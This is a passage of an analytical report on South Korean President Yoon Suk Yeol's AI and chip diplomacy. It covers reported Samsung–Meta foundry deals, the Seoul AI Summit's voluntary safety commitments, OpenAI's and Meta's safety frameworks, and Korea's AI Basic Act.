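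Lee Jae-yong visited Zuckerberg at his home in Palo Alto on 11 June 2024, and they discussed AI and virtual reality. The Korea Daily's *Samsung chief Lee meets Meta, Amazon, Qualcomm CEOs to discuss AI* repeated the February remark about relying less on TSMC and attributed it to Zuckerberg himself. Samsung declined to confirm that it would make chips for Meta. Contact at this level is some reason to think that Meta was considering Samsung, but it does not show that Meta placed an order.

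### Who makes Meta's chips

TSMC made the first MTIA chips on a 7-nanometre process, and early in 2026 it still seemed to have Meta's business. TrendForce's *Meta’s MTIA-3 AI Chip Reportedly Tipped for 2H26 Debut* relays a report from Taiwan's Commercial Times, based on supply-chain sources, that TSMC would make both MTIA-2 and MTIA-3 on a 3-nanometre process. MTIA-2 was already in production, with design help from Broadcom. Meta had finished designing MTIA-3 and sent it for manufacture in the third quarter of 2025.

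In April 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would develop several more generations of its MTIA chips with Broadcom, which would work on chip design, packaging and networking. Meta initially committed to more than one gigawatt of computing capacity and expected to deploy several gigawatts over time. The agreement runs through 2029 and the new chips will use a 2-nanometre process, according to The Next Web's *Meta and Broadcom extend their AI chip deal to 2029* (2026). Meta did not name a foundry, so either TSMC or Samsung could make the chips.

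At the beginning of June, Korean media reported that Meta had asked to suspend a custom chip project it had been developing with System LSI, Samsung's chip design division (Farooqui, 2026, *Meta reportedly ends custom chip development work with Samsung*). The reason was unclear.

### A reported order for 10 trillion won

But a month later, on 3 July 2026, the Seoul Economic Daily reported that Samsung would make Meta's third-generation MTIA chips on its 2-nanometre process, in a deal worth more than 10 trillion won (about $6.5 billion). The fullest summary, Cailian Press' *2nm代工再爆单！三星拿下Meta巨额ASIC订单 积压订单冲刺50万亿韩元* (2026), attributes the story to unnamed industry sources and describes production in the hundreds of thousands of units. Meta reportedly wanted a new generation of chips every six months, which was too fast for its own designers, so Samsung's System LSI division was helping with the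 early design work.

Other outlets relayed the same report with different degrees of confidence. Shaik (2026) writes that Meta had selected Samsung, though the article's headline, *Samsung reportedly in talks to make 2nm AI chips*, mentions only talks. Newsquawk's *Samsung Foundry (005930 KS) is reportedly in talks with Meta (META)* also describes the companies as being in talks. Wang (2026), in *Samsung Foundry comeback builds as Meta, Anthropic weigh chip deals*, says only that Meta was considering Samsung.

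The report is also hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. If Meta had sent MTIA-3 to TSMC in 2025, it could not simply have Samsung make the same design on a different process. Either one of the reports is wrong or the generations are numbered differently in them, so that Samsung's "third generation" is a later chip than TSMC's MTIA-3. Meta planned four new generations within two years, which makes such confusion likely. System LSI's involvement is also odd, since Meta had reportedly stopped working with it a month before and already had Broadcom as a design partner.

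On its earnings call of 30 July, Samsung said it had won 2-nanometre orders from major cloud companies, which it did not name, and that these customers had begun designing their products. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics* (2026) reports that Samsung named Broadcom as a customer with which it was discussing projects. Meta could be one of the unnamed companies. But chips take so long to design that a customer that had only just begun would not have them in mass production in 2026, when Meta's third generation was supposed to arrive.

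Samsung might also get Meta's business through Broadcom. Six days before the call, Samsung and Broadcom had agreed on the $200 billion partnership announced during Lee Jae Myung's visit to San Francisco. Its foundry work was to use processes of 2 nanometres and below. *Samsung wins $200 billion order to supply chips to Broadcom* (Kim, 2026) calls the agreement a contract, but Financial News' *Samsung’s unmatched strength in memory, foundry and packaging keeps winning new orders* (2026) calls it a memorandum of understanding. Financial News also reports speculation that a large order would follow, which suggests that Broadcom had not yet placed one. If Broadcom has chips made at Samsung, Meta's MTIA could be among them. However, neither article mentions Meta, which is missing from Financial News' list of Samsung's AI customers, a list that includes Nvidia, OpenAI, Tesla and Apple.

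Samsung is probably competing seriously for Meta's chips, but the evidence for a firm order is thin. Neither company had publicly confirmed one by December 2026.

Even if the order were confirmed, it would not show that Yoon's meeting had led to it. According to Shaik, Samsung was reportedly chosen because TSMC lacked room, as Apple, Nvidia and other large customers had booked its advanced production lines. This differs from the geopolitical reason that Yoon's official gave in 2024, and it would have applied whether or not Zuckerberg had visited Yongsan. Yoon had also been out of office for more than a year by then.

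According to the latest reports, Samsung is preparing a custom version of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for Meta's in-house AI chip (EconoTimes, *Samsung’s Meta HBM Base Die*, 17 November 2026; Farooqui, *Samsung reportedly making custom memory for Meta's AI chips*, 18 November 2026). The bottom layer of each HBM stack, called the base die, controls the memory above it. Samsung plans to make this layer on its 2-nanometre foundry process, which would give its foundry a small part in Meta's accelerator even if TSMC makes the processor.

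## AI rules in Yoon's diplomacy, from New York to the Seoul summit

Yoon could propose AI rules on his own authority, although he could not place chip orders. He began on 21 September 2022, ten weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, with a speech at New York University that his office called the New York Initiative. In *Keynote Address by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the Digital Vision Forum*, he called for a new "digital order" in which technology would expand freedom and everyone would have equal access to data. He wanted "a fair and reasonable framework of voluntary norms". He mentioned AI once, saying that humans would live alongside it. The speech was not binding and proposed no law or institution.

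### A UN body for digital rules

Yoon made a much more demanding proposal, his next major one, in Paris on 21 June 2023, twelve days after he met Altman. He cited ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's LLaMA as systems approaching human creativity, and called for an international organisation to set rules on digital ethics, preferably under UN leadership (*Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the Paris Digital Vision Forum*, 2023). Developers would have to share information about risks promptly, and violations should be "strictly sanctioned".

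Yoon had moved from voluntary norms to sanctions in nine months. His spokesman, Lee Do-woon, linked the new proposal to Altman, telling reporters that Yoon had discussed the need for digital norms with both Altman and Musk, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Declares Paris Initiative*. But in the published accounts of the Altman meeting, Yoon raised international norms himself and Altman agreed, so the meeting probably gave Yoon a useful endorsement for something he already wanted to do.

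OpenAI's proposed watchdog would inspect only the most powerful AI projects, while Yoon's would cover all digital technology, including rights to data, payment for those who produce it, and unequal access between countries. Yoon's version would be much harder to agree on, because governments that could accept inspections of a few large laboratories may still disagree about who owns data. Yoon did not explain who would impose the sanctions or on whom.

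Lee Do-woon also cited Korea's own interests, saying that if the organisation and its norms were established, there would at least be a system that did not disadvantage Korea. This is a sensible aim for a country that exports technology but is too small to set world standards alone.

Yoon repeated the proposal in New York that September and at Stanford University in November, beside Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida. In *Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at a Summit Discussion*, Yoon (2023) wanted Korea, the United States and Japan to lead the talks so that the rules would fit the values of liberal democracy. That approach seems unlikely to produce universal rules under the UN, where China and Russia would also have a say. Yoon also traced the idea of a UN body to his General Assembly speech of September 2022, although he proposed no such body in his New York University speech that same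 week.

The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. Neither can make rules or punish anyone, so the organisation Yoon proposed has still not been created.

### The Digital Bill of Rights

At home, the government turned the speeches into a charter. It had announced the plan in May 2023, before Yoon met Altman, as a follow-up to the New York Initiative, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Will AI Copyright Be Recognized*. Yoon presented the charter's five principles at New York University on 21 September 2023, and the science ministry published the full text four days later.

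The Digital Bill of Rights has six chapters and 28 articles, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Government Announces 'Digital Bill of Rights'*. Much of it has little to do with AI, including provisions on access to self-service kiosks, the right to see, correct and delete one's personal information, and rest for remote workers. Other articles call for systematic management of digital risks, the removal of unreasonable regulations, and international norms. The charter does not settle who owns works that AI creates. Park Yun-kyu, the vice science minister, called that a separate issue.

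The Digital Bill of Rights is not legally binding. The journalist Jae-lim Lee reported in *Gov't hopes 'Digital Bill of Rights' will set global standard* that Park hoped it would guide lawmakers and companies much as the constitution guides the courts. The comparison overstates the charter's force, because South Korea's Constitutional Court can strike down a law that violates the constitution, whereas the charter gives nobody a right to sue. Its practical effect depended on later legislation, and the ministry said it would prepare an AI act.

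Altman had suggested expanding system-chip capacity, removing restrictions on business, and leading on international norms, and the charter came close to two of these. In *Keynote address by President Yoon Suk Yeol*, Yoon (2023) said the authorities must actively remove "ineffective regulations that stifle innovation", and he again called for universal norms. He also warned that AI-driven disinformation could threaten liberal democracy, five months before he told Zuckerberg much the same thing.

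Yoon's position therefore had the same apparent tension as Altman's. Yoon wanted strict international sanctions, but *South Korea*, by the lawyers Park, Chae and Mok, describes a government that preferred to let the AI industry regulate itself. One defence of this combination is that strict global rules burden Korean companies and their foreign rivals equally, whereas strict national rules put Korean companies at a disadvantage. But Koreans would have had little legal protection until the global rules existed.

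### More money for AI, less for research

Yoon's promises on industry were far more specific. On 9 April 2024, the day before the National Assembly election, he announced that Korea would invest 9.4 trillion won (about $7 billion) in AI and AI chips by 2027, and create a fund of 1.4 trillion won (about $1 billion) for innovative AI chip companies. He called competition in chips an "industrial war", according to the Asia Business Daily. The plan covered research on high-bandwidth memory that can also process data, processors specialised for AI, and neuromorphic chips, whose design imitates the brain. It would also put Korean-made AI chips in the country's data centres.

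This overlapped with Altman's advice to expand system-chip capacity, but the new money was mainly for developing chips. Private companies were still to build the plants near Seoul, at about 66 times the cost. Yoon promised them electricity and water, and said environmental reviews and land compensation would take less than half the usual time. If the plan produced successful Korean chip designers, Samsung's foundry could get orders from them without Yoon having to persuade a foreign executive.

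He also announced a national AI committee, which he launched on 26 September 2024 and chaired himself. It had thirty members from outside government and ten ministers, according to the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024). It aimed to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. Neither announcement defined a measure for this, but the United States and China were so far ahead that the practical goal was third place. At the launch, a little over two months before he declared martial law, Yoon promised to reform copyright and privacy rules so that they protected "core values" without obstructing innovation.

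Critics pointed out that Yoon was making these promises while he cut public research. A week after the Paris speech, he ordered ministries to review research spending from scratch, complaining that recipients shared it out among themselves. The government's research and development budget fell from 31.1 trillion won in 2023 to 26.5 trillion in 2024, a cut of about 15%. Scientists and opposition politicians said the cut would interrupt projects and put young researchers out of work. In February 2024, less than two weeks before Zuckerberg's visit, security guards carried a graduate out of a ceremony at KAIST, a leading science university, after he shouted at Yoon to restore the money.

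The government replied that it was removing waste and moving funds to advanced fields and international projects. Yoon told his Stanford audience that he would "significantly increase" support for global joint research in 2024 and make that money easier to spend. Some of the old spending may well have been wasteful, and a smaller budget can still include more money for AI. But chip and AI companies recruit people trained in Korean laboratories, and partnerships with foreign universities do not easily replace those laboratories. For 2025 the government proposed 29.7 trillion won, which reversed most of the cut. It presented this as investment in better projects, though such a quick reversal suggests the original cut went too far.

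### OpenAI and Meta at the AI Seoul Summit

South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, less than three months after Yoon met Zuckerberg. It followed a November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, which had focused on safety. Yoon and British prime minister Rishi Sunak chaired the leaders' session online.

In his opening remarks, Yoon presented the summit as a continuation of his New York and Paris speeches (*Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). He added innovation and inclusivity to safety, with inclusivity meaning that people should benefit from AI wherever they live and whatever they earn. He also warned about fake news that uses deepfakes and said Korea would open its own AI safety institute.

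Critics complained that the wider agenda diluted what had made the British summit unique. In *The AI Seoul Summit*, Allen and Adamson of the Washington think tank CSIS saw some merit in this complaint but still considered the event important, partly because ten countries and the European Union agreed there that their AI safety institutes would cooperate.

OpenAI and Meta took part in the leaders' session, according to the Canadian Prime Minister's office. Altman had attended Bletchley in person, but the Seoul summit drew less senior people from governments and companies, the Manila Bulletin reported. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, discussed the company's new safety commitments in The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024). The Asia Business Daily's *JY Attending AI Seoul Summit* lists Meta among the participants but does not name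 its delegate.

The summit's agenda only partly matched what Yoon had discussed privately with Altman and Zuckerberg. Innovation was the closest match, since he had spent much of both meetings on chips, devices and Korean companies. Safety had come up in the Altman meeting as a general wish for international norms, and in the Zuckerberg meeting only as disinformation. Inclusivity does not appear in the published accounts of either meeting. Foundry orders, so important in the private talks, were not on the summit's agenda, although Samsung's chairman used his speech there to praise his company's low-power chips.

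### What the companies promised and published

OpenAI and Meta were among 16 organisations that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day of the Seoul summit. "Frontier AI" here means general-purpose systems at least as capable as the most advanced existing ones. Each organisation promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and explain how the organisation would stay below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a system if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The UK and South Korean governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) describes the commitments as voluntary and provides for no inspectors or penalties.

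The signatories also promised tools that help users recognise AI-generated sound and images. On 22 May, 14 companies signed a separate document, the Seoul AI Business Pledge. It was the summit's main corporate promise on fake news, and it included watermarks for AI-generated content and measures against misinformation. OpenAI signed it, but Meta, which Yoon had personally asked to fight fake news, is not on the list in The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024).

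OpenAI (2023) had published a safety framework five months before the summit. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and the ability of AI to improve itself. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had stopped assessing the risk of manipulation under the framework and would handle it through its terms of service and by monitoring use. OpenAI would also consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a competitor had already released a similar one.

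That exception fits poorly with the Seoul promise not to deploy a system whose risks remain intolerable. OpenAI could argue that a second dangerous model adds little risk once the first is available, but if every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all. The commitments do let companies change their approach if they explain the change publicly, so OpenAI did not clearly break them.

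Within a year of the Seoul summit, OpenAI had dropped manipulation as a risk category from its main framework. In May 2026, it published another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices matched new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). This framework lists harmful manipulation as a risk category, as does the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. European regulation probably led OpenAI to include the category again.

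The original framework still matters in practice. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

Meta is better evidence that the commitments had an effect, because it had no comparable framework before Seoul. It published its Frontier AI Framework days before the French summit, and describes a later version as in line with the commitments it signed in May 2024. In April 2026 it replaced the framework with a stricter version, which added loss of control of an AI system to the chemical, biological and cyber risks already covered. According to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the company also published its first safety report under the new rules, for a model called Muse Spark, and concluded that the model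 lacked the autonomy to pose a loss-of-control risk.

Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company's chief AI officer and director of alignment and risk assign a model's risk level, and either of them can then approve its release. Outside experts may contribute, but Meta decides. The framework's three areas of catastrophic risk do not include disinformation.

### The AI Basic Act

Korea's binding rules came from the National Assembly, which had started work on them before Altman's visit. In February 2023 a subcommittee approved a draft law that would generally have let companies release AI products first and face regulation afterwards. Civic groups and the National Human Rights Commission objected that this would leave people unprotected. The draft lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024.

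The new Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, twelve days after it impeached Yoon, which suspended his powers. The act merged 19 bills and left out the principle of releasing first and regulating later. It took effect on 22 January 2026, more than nine months after Yoon's removal.

The act combines support for the industry with a limited set of duties. Companies must tell users when a service uses generative AI and label its output, with a clear notice on realistic fakes. "High-impact" AI, used in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, requires risk management, human oversight and explanations of how the system reaches its results. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, a level only the largest reach, must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative.

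Enforcement has been light. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is trivial for OpenAI or Meta, and the science ministry said it would impose no fines for at least the first year, which still had more than a month left in December 2026. The labelling duty falls on the company that provides an AI service, so it does not oblige Facebook to remove a fake video that a user posts.

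The act matches Altman's advice only in part. It supports AI development and data centres, but does little directly for system-chip production. It adds restrictions on AI companies, although far fewer than the EU's law. It also gave Korea one of the world's first general AI laws, which strengthens the country's claim to lead on norms. The act more closely resembles other things OpenAI had said in 2023. Its special duties for the largest models resemble OpenAI's proposal to regulate above a threshold of computing power, and its high-impact category fits Brockman's view that rules should differ by sector. These similarities are no evidence that Korean legislators followed his advice, because the EU's AI Act has both features too and the legislators were already drafting their own bills before Altman arrived.
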